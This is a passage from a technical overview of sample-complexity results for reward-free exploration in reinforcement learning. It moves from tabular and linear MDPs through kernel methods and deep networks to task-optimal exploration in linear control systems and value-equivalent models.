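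At an accuracy of ε = 0.2, the guarantee that needs the fewest episodes for a million hidden rewards is the one Ménard and colleagues proved for all rewards. Ridel and Cohen's guarantee needs fewer once ε is below about 1/H, which is 0.05 here. At ε = 0.01 it needs about a fifth as many, but the reduction gets close to the full factor of S only when ε is well below 0.00005. Chen and Zhang leave open whether an algorithm for hidden rewards can do without the second term.

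### How one factor of S can be enough

Li and colleagues' algorithm explores in two rounds and then plans. In the first round, the agent learns where policies lead, working forward through the episode from the observed starting states. At each step h, it chooses a mixture of policies that covers that step well, runs the mixture for N episodes, and estimates the transition probabilities at step h by counting. It ignores the estimates for any state-action pair with too few observations. From the rest, it can calculate how often any policy, even one it has never run, would be in each state at step h + 1.

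In the second round, the agent gathers the K episodes it will plan with, again using a mixture of policies. The mixture is chosen to maximise the sum, over all states, actions and steps, of the logarithm of how often it visits each combination. A tiny constant added to each frequency keeps the logarithm finite. The logarithm discourages neglecting rare states, because halving the visits to a rare state lowers the sum as much as halving the visits to a common one.

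A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 shows why this is a good choice. For any policy, we can divide how often it visits each state-action pair at each step by how often the mixture does. The theorem implies that these ratios add up to at most SAH. The algorithm finds only an approximate maximum, which raises the limit to 2SAH. Jin and colleagues' dataset also has a limit of 2SAH, but it applies to each ratio separately rather than to their sum.

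Planning starts once the agent has the reward function. The planner is pessimistic, so it subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action, and the penalty is larger where there are fewer observations. A policy therefore looks good only if the data support it. How far the chosen policy falls short of the best policy for that reward depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and errors elsewhere do little harm.

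The squared shortfall is at most about the product of two quantities, divided by K. The first is the variance of the next state's value, summed over an episode, which is at most about H^2 because an episode's total reward cannot exceed H. The second is the sum of the ratios, which is about SAH. The squared shortfall is therefore at most about S A H^3 / K, and setting this equal to ε^2 gives K = S A H^3 / ε^2.

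A second factor of S is avoided because of how the planner uses the data. It works backwards, evaluating each action at step h with values already computed for step h + 1. The algorithm selects its samples so that those values are independent of the chance errors in the counts for step h, and the errors therefore mostly cancel, as they did for the 500 end states chosen beforehand. If someone designs the reward after looking at the counts, this independence is lost. To cover that case, Li and colleagues use the same exploration method but make K larger by a factor of S.

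The enormous second term comes from the first round. Ridel and Cohen replaced that round's many separate stages with a single run of a learning algorithm. The reward for each state, action and step is 1/(c + the number of visits so far), where c is a constant, so it falls with each visit. The agent then collects the data using the average of all the policies from this run.

### A list the agent can see

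Chen and Zhang's algorithm can use the rewards to decide where to explore. It works in phases and gives each of the M rewards a weight. At the start of each episode, it draws a reward at random according to the weights and follows the policy with the highest optimistic value estimate for that reward. It adds the resulting transitions to one model shared by all the rewards.

After each phase, the agent runs each policy it has used eight more times and uses the new data to compute a cautious estimate of how well it can do on each reward. A large gap between the optimistic and cautious estimates means the agent still has a lot to learn about that reward, so the reward gets more weight in the next phase. The number of phases grows with log M, while their length hardly depends on M. This gives a bound of S A H^3 log M / ε^2 for any ε up to H, with no second term. In the example, a million known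 rewards take about 28 billion episodes, 14 times as many as one.

They also proved a lower bound of S A H^3 min(log M, S) / ε^2, using the tree with the waiting state. So that a short list of rewards would suffice, they chose each action's hidden pattern from a catalogue of L patterns, which means identifying it takes only log L units of information. The upper bound matches this lower bound when log M is at most S. For longer lists, Ménard and colleagues' algorithm for all rewards matches it.

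The lower bound has conditions that the example does not meet. It requires ε to be at most 1/192 and, with 1,000 states, episodes of at least 44 steps. M must also be at least a constant times (SHA^2)^2, which is 4 trillion here. So 14 times the data needed for one reward is enough for a million known rewards, but less might also be enough.

Chen and Zhang also ran their algorithm on small random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps. The number of episodes needed to bring the error on the worst reward down to 0.1, averaged over eight runs, rose from about 1,240 for 4 rewards to 3,153 for 128. So 32 times as many rewards took about 2.5 times as much data. This slow growth fits the theory, but for 4 rewards the formula gives 1.5 million episodes even without its constants, over a thousand times more than the algorithm needed.

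With 16 rewards, it had lower error at seven of nine data budgets than any of the four algorithms tested that explore without seeing the rewards. Jin and colleagues' algorithm did better at the other two. Every action could lead to every state, which made these environments easy to explore, so they hardly test the ability to reach remote states.

### How many goals are "any goal"?

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares one round of exploration for all rewards with learning k rewards separately, and finds that the two need the same amount of data at about k = S. In the example, someone who expects fewer than 1,000 tasks would use less data by starting again for each one. That comparison assumes that the agent keeps nothing from one task to the next. If the owner can list 1,000 tasks beforehand, Chen and Zhang's method handles them all with about 7 times the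 data needed for one. Exploring for every reward is therefore worth the extra data mainly when nobody can list the tasks in advance.

In the example, the list would need about e^1000 entries, a number with 435 digits, before it required as much exploration as covering all possible rewards. If reward functions are written in a notation with 8 bits per character, roughly 2^160 of them can be written in 20 characters, and covering them all would take about 111 times as much exploration as covering one. Covering every reward that can be written in about 180 characters would take as much exploration as covering all possible rewards. In an environment with a million states, that length rises to about 180,000 characters.

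Chen and Zhang's algorithm would need a manageable number of episodes for such lists, but no computer could run it, because it keeps a weight for each reward. The owner could even study the data before choosing a goal from the list, because the guarantee covers every entry at once. Chance errors in the data could be a problem only for a reward that is not on the list.

People often want to adjust the balance between a few objectives, such as a robot's speed, energy use and wear, and there are infinitely many ways to weight them. Having a good policy for each objective may not be enough for every weighting. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with three actions and two objectives. The first action scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, the second does the reverse, and the third scores 0.6 on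 both. The third action isn't the best for either objective alone, but it is when they count equally.

Wang studied learners with a simulator that lets them sample any action in any state directly. They need about S A H^3 min(S, log m) / ε^2 samples to serve every weighted mix of m known rewards, where H is now the effective horizon of a task that never ends but discounts later rewards. The upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithms when ε is at most H/4096. Earlier upper bounds for this setting grew in proportion to m. Covering infinitely many mixes adds few samples because an average of a limited number of the listed rewards, with repeats allowed, comes close to any mix, so a finite set of averages can stand in for all of them.

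Wang's learner samples every state and action equally often and uses the rewards only afterwards, so during data collection it needs to know only the number of rewards, not what they are. With a simulator, hiding the rewards during this stage therefore requires no extra samples. This suggests that the second terms for hidden lists are large because the right states are hard to reach without a simulator.

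All the bounds for an unlimited number of reward functions assume that the planner receives the reward function itself. For a planner that sees only sampled rewards, Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of episodes must grow at least as fast as S A H^2 log N / ε^2 for N tasks, and the log N factor keeps growing past S. With enough tasks, noise in the reward samples will mislead the planner on at least one of them, however well it knows the transitions, so no finite dataset can serve an unlimited number of tasks of this kind.

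## Large environments, where the outcome depends on structure

Bounds that grow with the number of states, S, are useless for camera images. Even at 10 × 10 pixels, there are 2^100 possible black-and-white images, or about 10^30. An agent that saw a billion new images per second would need 40 trillion years to see them all. A robot whose joints move continuously has infinitely many states, so the bounds guarantee nothing for it.

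In environments this large, an agent must use what it learns in one state to predict what will happen in others. The simplest way to do this is with a feature map φ, which describes each pair of state and action by a list of d numbers. An engineer can design the map by hand or take it from a neural network trained beforehand. If situations with similar features behave alike, the agent can learn about states it has never visited, and d might replace S in the bounds, depending on what the features capture.

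### Two kinds of linearity

The most widely used assumption is the linear MDP (short for Markov decision process), in which the transition probabilities and the rewards are both linear in the features:

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′) and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The agent knows φ but not μ_h or θ_h.

Suppose the features are three proportions that add up to 1, and the environment has three pools of next states. An action with features (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) draws the next state from the first pool half the time, from the second 30% of the time and from the third 20% of the time. The agent has only three pools to learn about, even if there are infinitely many states.

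This structure makes planning much easier because, for any assignment of values to the next states, the expected value after an action is linear in that action's features. The planner therefore needs only d numbers per step, which it can estimate by regression. It never has to estimate μ_h, which has entries for every possible next state, so it can find good policies without a world model in the sense of a predictor of next states. The agent instead reuses the dataset from one task to the next.

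A weaker assumption, called "linear Q*", requires only that the optimal value function Q* be linear in the features. Q*_h(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s at step h and acting as well as possible afterwards. The transitions need not be linear in the features, so the features help to describe how good each action is but not necessarily where it leads. Every linear MDP satisfies this assumption, and so do many other environments.

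### Uncertainty as the reward

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended Jin and colleagues' protocol to linear MDPs. For each step h, their explorer keeps a d × d matrix

Λ_h = I + Σ φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the states and actions visited at step h so far. The matrix records how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space. The uncertainty about a state and action is then

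u_h(s, a) = min{ β √[ φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) ], H },

where β is proportional to dH, apart from a logarithm.

If there are two features and all 99 visits so far had features (1, 0), the square root is 0.1 for every state and action with those features, including ones the agent has never visited. It is 1 for features (0, 1), for which there are no data, and about 0.61 for (0.8, 0.6), which lies between the two. A finite table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA. The square root is then 1/√(1 + n) after n visits to the pair, much like the visit-counting bonuses described earlier.

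The explorer uses u_h/H as its reward (dividing by H keeps the reward between 0 and 1). Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, using regression to estimate how much uncertainty each action could lead to later. It adds u_h to these estimates to make them optimistic, then follows the policy with the highest estimates, so it will pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. In the planning phase, the agent runs the same regression with the real reward in place of u_h/H.

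The proof works by limiting how much uncertainty can be left. With only d independent directions in feature space, the explorer cannot keep finding large uncertainties for long. After K episodes, even the policy that is best at finding uncertainty can expect a total exploration reward of at most about √(d³H⁴/K). Once the planner has a real reward, it overestimates each action by at most a small multiple of u_h. Because u_h is H times the exploration reward, its policy falls short of the best one by at most about H√(d³H⁴/K), or √(d³H⁶/K). Setting this equal to ε gives

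K = d³H⁶ / ε².

This many episodes are enough for any number of reward functions that are linear in the features, and the number doesn't depend on S or A. With 10 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 1.6 trillion episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. That is close to the 2 trillion for the 1,000-state table in the previous section, but the linear figure would be the same with infinitely many states.

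### When only the values are linear

Wang and colleagues also proved that the weaker assumption is not enough. They constructed environments with a linear Q* in which any reward-free explorer needs a number of episodes proportional to 2^H to find a 0.1-optimal policy with 90% probability. These environments are deterministic, and their number of features grows only polynomially with H. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that a polynomial number of episodes is enough if the agent can see the reward while it explores a deterministic environment with a linear Q*.

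The construction is a binary tree. At each step the agent turns left or right, and it knows in advance where every turn leads except at the bottom. One of the 2^(H−2) state-action pairs there, chosen at random, leads to a special state, and all the others lead to a dead end. The special state has two actions, and one of them, chosen in advance by a coin toss, leads to the final reward of 0.5.

Each state-action pair in the tree has a feature vector that is nearly orthogonal to all the others at the same level. A space with polynomially many dimensions can contain exponentially many such vectors. The rewards are set so that Q* is 0.5 along the path to the special state and at most 0.01 in absolute value everywhere else in the tree. A linear function gives exactly these values if its weight vector at each level is half the feature vector of the correct action.

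Until it finds the special state, an explorer that cannot see rewards gets the same observations wherever that state is hidden. With H = 40 there are 275 billion combinations to try, and after 11 billion episodes the explorer has at most a 4% chance of having found it. The reward function may later reveal the path to the special state, but both actions there have a reward of zero at that step, so the planner has to guess which one is correct unless the explorer has been there. An agent that sees rewards while exploring has an advantage, because the construction also needs tiny rewards elsewhere in the tree, and these depend on where the special state is.

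The explorer for linear MDPs would not detect this failure. Its uncertainty depends only on the features, so it would shrink after a polynomial number of episodes, with nearly all the combinations still untried. That would be justified in a linear MDP, where the features determine where actions lead, but in the tree they do not. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward-free learning might need features that encode the environment's dynamics. An agent with a simulator that can start from any state avoids the problem because it can try both actions in the special state. Wang and colleagues proved that with such a simulator, a polynomial number of samples is enough in any deterministic environment with a linear Q*.

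Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, object that the exponential bound covers too broad a class of environments to show what is possible in linear MDPs. They study "linear mixture" MDPs, in which the features contain much more information about the dynamics. The agent is given d models of the environment, and the true transition probabilities are a weighted sum of the models' probabilities, with unknown weights. For example, an engineer might have three simulators of a robot with different amounts of friction. Estimating the weights gives the agent an explicit world model, and the reward need not be linear. If the transition rules are the same at every step, a number of episodes proportional to H⁴d(H + d)/ε² is enough for any reward function.

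### Why the factor of S disappears

For linear MDPs, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced the d³ in the bound to d². Their explorer sorts the directions in feature space by how hard they are to reach. Each group is at most half as likely to come up as the one before, whatever the policy, and the explorer tolerates twice as much uncertainty about it. Errors there do little harm, as with Jin and colleagues' insignificant states, so the harder groups add few episodes to the total, which is about

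d²H⁵ / ε² + d^(9/2) H⁶ / ε.

The explorer also gathers data for each step separately. This keeps the planner's values independent of chance errors, as in Li and colleagues' method, and here it also saves a factor of d. The second term can again be larger than the first. With 10 features and 20 steps, it is larger unless ε is below about 0.00016.

Wagenmaker and colleagues then proved that an agent told the reward from the start also needs at least about d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case. So if ε is small, hiding the reward does not worsen the dependence on d.

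Their lower bound starts from a one-step problem. The agent chooses any direction in d-dimensional space, and its chance of success depends on how well that direction matches a hidden one, whose d entries are equal in size but can each be positive or negative. Each try is spread over all the entries, so it provides very little information about any one sign. If the entries have size on the order of √(d/K), K tries provide too little information to identify the d signs. Getting a fixed share of the signs wrong reduces expected reward by about d/√K, so an error of ε requires about d²/ε² tries. The same problem can be written as a linear MDP in which the reward is known and the hidden direction affects the transitions.

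This result is consistent with the factor of S in finite environments, even though a finite environment is also a linear MDP, with d = SA. The lower bound shows only that some d-dimensional linear MDPs are this hard. In those MDPs, the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions whose features point in every direction, whereas in a finite environment each action's features point along its own axis.

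In the example with 1,000 states and 10 actions, d is 10,000 and d² is 100 million. Leaving out the factors of H and ε, the sample requirement for a tabular algorithm is SA = 10,000 if it is given the reward and S²A = 10 million if it must serve all rewards. Moving from tables to linear MDPs therefore multiplies the worst-case requirement by 10,000 when the reward is known, but by only 10 when it is not. The gap closes mainly because knowing the reward helps less in the hardest linear MDPs, not because reward-free exploration needs fewer samples.

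A gap remains between H⁵ and H². *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares later results and credits Hu and colleagues (2022) with an upper bound of d²H⁴/ε² and a lower bound of d²H³/ε², which differ by a factor of H.

The guarantee for "any number of rewards" covers rewards that are linear in the features. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that their method also works for non-linear rewards if the planner can look up the reward of any state and action. With a linear reward, the planner needs the reward only at the states and actions in its data.

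### Non-linear functions and unknown features

A neural network is not a linear function of fixed features. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, let the agent use any class of value functions that meets certain conditions. Their algorithm, RFOLIVE, adapts OLIVE, which starts with a set of candidate value functions and eliminates those inconsistent with the data. A value function is consistent if the value of an action equals its reward plus the expected value of the next state.

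RFOLIVE explores by running OLIVE with the reward set to zero everywhere. The true value of every policy is then zero, so any candidate value function that predicts a positive value must be wrong. The agent follows the policy of the most optimistic remaining candidate, finds a step where that candidate's predictions are inconsistent, and saves the data that show the inconsistency. It stops when the most optimistic candidate's predictions are nearly consistent along the path its policy takes.

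When a real reward is given, the planner uses the saved data to eliminate value functions for that reward. This works because the candidates in the first phase were differences between pairs of functions in the class. If a value function is badly wrong about the new reward, one of these differences has the same inconsistency and predicts a large positive value under zero reward. The agent must already have eliminated that candidate, and the same data eliminates the wrong value function.

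RFOLIVE needs two main conditions. The first is completeness, which means that calculating backward one step from any values in the function class gives values that are also in the class. The second is a low "Bellman-Eluder dimension", which roughly means that the agent cannot keep finding policies that expose errors its earlier data missed. Under these conditions, the number of episodes is polynomial in H, this dimension, 1/ε, and the complexity of the function class and of the class of possible rewards. Earlier methods for some of these settings also had to assume that the agent could reach every state or feature direction with reasonable probability, which RFOLIVE does not need. However, RFOLIVE is computationally inefficient in general because it has to search the whole set of remaining candidates.

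Chen, Modi and colleagues also consider an agent that has a list of candidate feature maps but does not know which is right. They compare environments with linear transitions to a broader class with "linear completeness", in which the features need only satisfy the completeness condition for linear value functions. The table shows when a polynomial number of episodes is enough. To count as polynomial, the number may depend on the length of the list only through its logarithm.

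| What is linear in the features | Agent knows the features | Agent has a list of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Enough | Enough, if there are few actions |
| Only the backward calculation | Enough | Not enough |

In the bottom right case, the number of episodes must grow either polynomially with the length of the list or exponentially with H. Neither a simulator nor knowing the reward would help, so the difficulty comes from the missing features rather than from exploring without a reward.

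With a known reward, and under suitable structural conditions, it is enough for the function class to contain the optimal value function. "On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL" suggests that reward-free exploration needs more than this, though it leaves the question open. RFOLIVE can fail without completeness, but a different algorithm might still succeed.

### Similarity in place of features

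Kernel methods replace the list of features with a function k that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. This is equivalent to having infinitely many features of decreasing importance. The agent predicts the value of a new pair from similar pairs it has already tried, and is less certain about pairs unlike any it has tried.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) first considers an agent that has a simulator and always samples the state-action pair it is most uncertain about. Without a simulator, the agent has to reach that pair by acting in the environment, and the paper's algorithm takes H times as many episodes. Each episode is devoted to one step, and the agent keeps only the transition at that step. It discards the others because its choices at those steps depended on the outcomes of earlier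 transitions, which would bias the estimates.

If the importance of the m-th feature falls as m^(−p), the number of episodes without a simulator is at most about

H · (H³ / ε)^(2 + 2/(p−1)).

For the Matérn family of kernels, which are common in statistics, the exponent is 2 + D/ν, where D is the combined dimension of the state and action and ν measures how smooth the functions are. This dependence on ε matches a known lower bound for one-step problems. An earlier bound by Shuang Qiu and colleagues could be infinite for the same kernels.

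The exponent can still be very large. With ν = 2.5 and two dimensions, halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by about 7. For a robot with 20 dimensions, it multiplies the number by 1,024. A kernel lets the agent handle infinitely many states, but the guarantee is of little practical use in high dimensions unless the environment is very smooth.

Kayal and colleagues ran small experiments, in which states and actions were single numbers between 0 and 1 and episodes had 10 steps. Averaged over 80 runs, their algorithm without a simulator did better than Qiu and colleagues' algorithm with each of the three kernels they tried, and their algorithm with a simulator did best. A simpler rule, which at each step takes the action the agent is most uncertain about and does not plan ahead, often did nearly as well as the full algorithm without a simulator. This rule might do much worse in an environment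 like the combination lock, where the agent has to plan to reach unfamiliar states.

### What deep networks lack

Kernel bounds cover one idealised kind of neural network, the very wide networks described by the "neural tangent kernel", whose features hardly change during training. Networks used in practice learn their features during training, so the guarantees above do not apply to them unless someone shows that the learned features meet the conditions.

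*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* warns that applying linear-MDP bounds to the features of an arbitrary deep network can give misleading confidence. The survey suggests collecting data with a random policy, fitting linear value functions, and measuring on fresh data whether their inconsistencies grow with episode length. If they do, the features are inadequate. Passing the check is weaker evidence that they are adequate, because a random policy rarely visits states that are hard to reach. In the binary tree above, it would almost never find the special state.

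Junkai Zhang and colleagues developed GFA-RFE, an algorithm meant to be closer to practice. For general function classes, it is guaranteed to need at most about H⁴d²/ε² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the class. The algorithm needs a reliable measure of uncertainty, so for deep networks they substituted the variance between several networks' value estimates. Nobody has proved that this variance is accurate enough for the guarantee to hold.

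They tested this version on eight tasks with a simulated two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The agents followed the reward-free protocol and got no further practice once they had a task. GFA-RFE had the highest average score of the eight methods on one task, making the walker stand (925, against 891 for the next best). Disagreement, a 2019 method without a comparable guarantee, uses the variance between several networks' predictions of the next state as its reward. It scored higher than GFA-RFE on six of the eight tasks, although some of the differences on the walker were tiny. The theory led to a competitive method, but the scores are not evidence that having a proof for an idealised version made exploration better.

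Theorists are still working mainly on simpler function classes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview from October, describes optimistic exploration with "low-complexity" functions, particularly linear ones, as a major research direction. In July, *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed a way to bring kernel-style uncertainty into deep reinforcement learning. The method computes an exploration bonus directly from randomly generated features, so the agent does not have to train a network to estimate uncertainty. The paper bounds the approximation error, but the agent adds the bonus to the reward of a known task. The method would need further analysis to guarantee good policies for rewards the agent sees only after exploring.

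## Linear control, where exploring for the task can need far less data

The lower bounds in the previous sections apply to the hardest environments of each kind. In an easier environment, an agent that knows its task may be able to ignore much of what it could learn. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, worked out how much this reduces the data needed in individual linear control systems. In one of their examples, the data needed falls by a factor equal to the number of dimensions, and in another the reduction has no upper limit.

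### A linear system with a quadratic cost

Imagine a building with 50 rooms, each with its own heating and cooling unit. The state x lists how far each room's temperature is from its target, and the input u lists how hard each unit is working. In a linear dynamical system, the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise.

The matrix A describes how the temperatures change by themselves, and B describes how the units change them. Together they make up a world model with 5,000 numbers unknown to the agent, because as far as it knows, any room could affect any other.

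The task is to minimise the long-run average of a quadratic cost,

xᵀR_x x + uᵀR_u u,

where R_x sets how much temperature errors matter and R_u how much energy use matters. Engineers call this problem the linear quadratic regulator. The best policy always has the form u = Kx for some fixed matrix K, which is easy to compute once A and B are known.

The agent explores in one unbroken run of T steps, with a limit on the average squared size of its inputs, and then proposes a controller K. Only the cost of this final controller counts. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any input eventually dies away. The agent therefore cannot fall into a trap and doesn't need restarts.

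### Which errors matter

The agent estimates A and B by least squares and computes the best K as if the estimates were exact. For a long enough run, the excess cost of this controller over the best one is about

σ² tr(H Γ⁻¹) / T,

apart from constants and a logarithm. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The matrix H measures how much each error in the model worsens performance on the task. It is the second derivative of the excess cost with respect to the model used to design the controller, taken at the true model. The matrix Γ measures how strongly the data excite each direction, by averaging the products of the state and input entries over the run. A large entry in Γ means that the agent has seen large movements in the corresponding direction, which stand out from the noise.

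If errors in different directions do not interact, the trace is a sum of fractions h/g, one for each unknown number. Suppose there are two unknown numbers, an error in the first hurts 100 times as much as an error in the second, and the agent has one unit of excitation to divide between them. An even split gives 100/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 202. The best split gives the first number ten times as much excitation as the second and lowers the total to 121. The agent cannot ignore the second number entirely, because its fraction would become infinite.

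Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that no other way of using the same data can do much better on systems close to the true one. Such a guarantee, called instance-optimal, depends on the agent's actual system, whereas the earlier bounds depend only on quantities such as S and d.

### How TOPLE chooses its inputs

The best inputs depend on H and Γ, which depend on the unknown A and B. The TOPLE algorithm (short for "task-optimal experiment design") therefore alternates between improving its estimates of A and B and improving its inputs. It starts with random inputs and fits A and B to the results. It then treats the fitted model as true, calculates H, and looks for the inputs that would minimise tr(H Γ⁻¹) within the energy limit. It applies these inputs for twice as long as before, fits the model again and repeats.

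To make the search manageable, TOPLE considers only periodic inputs. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that some periodic input is always close to the best possible, and that an efficient search can find one. For large T, TOPLE's excess cost is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any exploration method can guarantee. The bound has a second term that scales as d⁵/T^(3/2) in d dimensions, so the run may have to be very long before the simple formula is accurate.

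Many algorithms try to keep costs low while they learn, instead of only exploring for the task, and the best of them accumulate an excess cost of about √T over T steps. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that any algorithm that does this well ends up with a controller whose excess cost shrinks no faster than 1/√T, compared with 1/T for TOPLE. Ignoring constants, those rates give excess costs of a thousandth and a millionth after a million steps. As such a low-cost algorithm improves, its input is nearly always close to the best Kx, so it learns little about what other inputs would do. The Push-T demonstrations had a similar weakness, because the experts' actions were almost predictable from their positions.

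### One costly room

Now suppose one of the 50 rooms is an archive, where temperature errors are extremely damaging. The rooms are otherwise identical. Each keeps a fraction ρ of its temperature error from one step to the next, and each unit affects only its own room. This is the system in Proposition 4.2 of the paper.

An explorer designed to model the whole building accurately treats every room alike, so the archive gets a fiftieth of the energy. TOPLE can give the archive a large share. When ρ is close enough to 1, the whole-model explorer's excess cost is about d times TOPLE's after the same number of steps. Excess cost falls as 1/T, so the whole-model explorer needs about 50 times as much data to produce an equally good controller, ignoring constants.

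That factor applies only in an extreme case. TOPLE must also check whether the other 49 rooms affect the archive, and this takes about as much data as it takes the whole-model explorer. The proof shows that the two excess costs are in the ratio

1 + d²(1 − ρ) to d + d²(1 − ρ),

again without constants. With 50 rooms and ρ = 0.99, this is 26 to 75, so TOPLE saves a factor of only about 3. At ρ = 0.9999 the factor is 40. The proof also makes the archive's extra cost 1/(1 − ρ)⁴ times the cost of an equal error in another room, which is 100 million times at ρ = 0.99.

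The paper also considers an explorer that knows the task but can only use random Gaussian inputs. Even with the best choice of how much noise to put into each room, its excess cost is d² times TOPLE's as ρ approaches 1, or 2,500 times in this building. A slow wave pushes a temperature the same way for many steps, so its effect builds up, while random pushes partly cancel out. The whole-model explorer does better than this one without knowing the task, so in this example a good choice of input signal helps more than knowing the task.

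### A room that holds its heat

In Proposition 4.1, errors in all the rooms matter equally, but only one room holds its heat, while the others lose all of theirs at every step. A small input changes the insulated room's temperature a lot, so a whole-model explorer soon has good data there and spends most of its energy on the other rooms.

However, disturbances build up in the insulated room for the same reason, so most of the cost arises there. TOPLE therefore learns that room more precisely than the rest. With 5 rooms and ρ = 0.999, the formulas, ignoring constants, imply that an explorer that minimises the total squared error in A and B has about 7 times TOPLE's excess cost, and one that minimises the largest error in any direction has about 200 times. Both factors grow without limit as ρ approaches 1.

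Wagenmaker and colleagues tested these predictions in simulation. They ran the insulated-room system with 5 dimensions and various values of ρ, and the costly-room system with ρ = 0.99 and various numbers of dimensions. After 60,000 steps, TOPLE had a clear advantage that grew with ρ and the number of dimensions roughly as predicted. They also tried a less contrived system with 5 dimensions, in which each coordinate feeds into the one before it and B and the costs are random. Averaged over 225 runs, TOPLE again did better than every alternative, even though the alternatives chose their inputs using the true A and B, which TOPLE had to learn.

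These results are convincing for small linear systems, but they do not show how large the gain usually is. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025), a study of the limits of active learning in linear systems, notes that several earlier analyses proved their experiment designs optimal without calculating their benefit over plain Gaussian noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues do compare the two, but in systems they constructed to bring out the difference. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) lists as a key open question how to choose the best inputs while ensuring that the learned model has the properties a controller needs.

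### When the task may change

TOPLE's advantage applies to one known task. If the owner later moves the archive to another room, the old data will contain little about the new room.

By a rough estimate that is not in the paper, TOPLE's advantage could disappear when there are several tasks. When ρ is very close to 1, a whole-model run takes about 50 times as much data as TOPLE needs for one costly room. Because the rooms are alike, the whole-model run serves equally well whichever room turns out to be costly, while TOPLE would need a separate run for each. The two approaches would therefore need the same amount of data after about as many tasks as there are dimensions, here 50. At ρ = 0.99, where TOPLE saves only a factor of 3, they would need the same amount after about three tasks.

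Beyond that point, the whole-model data remain useful. In this building they also serve tasks whose cost depends on a combination of rooms, such as a floor's average temperature, because every direction in the state space behaves alike. As in finite environments, this assumes that nobody chooses the combination by looking for errors in the data.

An owner often has some idea of what the tasks will be. If each possible task has a known probability, the expected excess cost is σ² tr(H̄ Γ⁻¹)/T, where H̄ is the average of H over the tasks, because excess cost is linear in H. When the costly room is equally likely to be any of the 50, the best inputs treat all the rooms alike, as the whole-model explorer does. Task-optimal and task-agnostic exploration are therefore two ends of a range, and the best position depends on how much the owner knows. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) addresses a case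 between the two. Its method can collect only a limited number of trajectories after an alarm about changed dynamics but before the next task is known, so it chooses them for their value across a distribution of possible tasks.

### How much a model must contain

If H is zero in some direction, small errors in that direction don't worsen the agent's performance. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) developed a similar idea for Markov decision processes in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They considered planners that evaluate a policy by repeatedly adding the immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same result in both.

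For example, suppose an action leads to three states with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the task assigns them values of 0, 1 and 2. The expected value is 1. A model that always predicts the middle state also gives 1, so it is adequate for this calculation. If a new task assigns the states values of 1, 0 and 1, the true expected value is 0.5, but the model gives 0.

Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of adequate models can only shrink as policies and value functions are added. The true model always remains in the set, and in the end it is the only one left. For a finite environment with known rewards, they also bounded how fast this happens. With m independent policies and k independent value functions, the set of adequate models has at most

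S(SA − mk)

dimensions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 independent policies, each new independent value function removes 10,000 dimensions from this limit. After 1,000 such functions there is no freedom left. This is not quite a count of tasks, because planning for a single task can involve many value functions.

The principle also gives a reason to prefer a task-specific model when the model has limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same data from a random policy, one to predict transitions as accurately as possible and the other to be value equivalent, and limited how complex each could be. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies in a maze of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, especially in the first two when capacity was tightest. The follow-up *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also criticizes ordinary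 model learning because it may spend effort on features of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

### From competence back to a model

The theorem of Richens and colleagues starts instead from a competent agent and recovers a world model from its choices. Besides the conditions mentioned earlier, it assumes that the transition probabilities never change, that the agent has at least two actions and that its policy is deterministic. It also requires competence at all goals up to a given length, though the proof uses only a small subset of these goals.

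In the proof, an observer estimates how often action a in state s leads to s′ by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Both require the agent to take that action in that state n times, but one requires that it lead to s′ at most k times and the other more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the observer can vary k and see where the choice switches. If n is 100 and the choice switches at around k = 30, the probability is about 0.3.

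In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The observer still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n.

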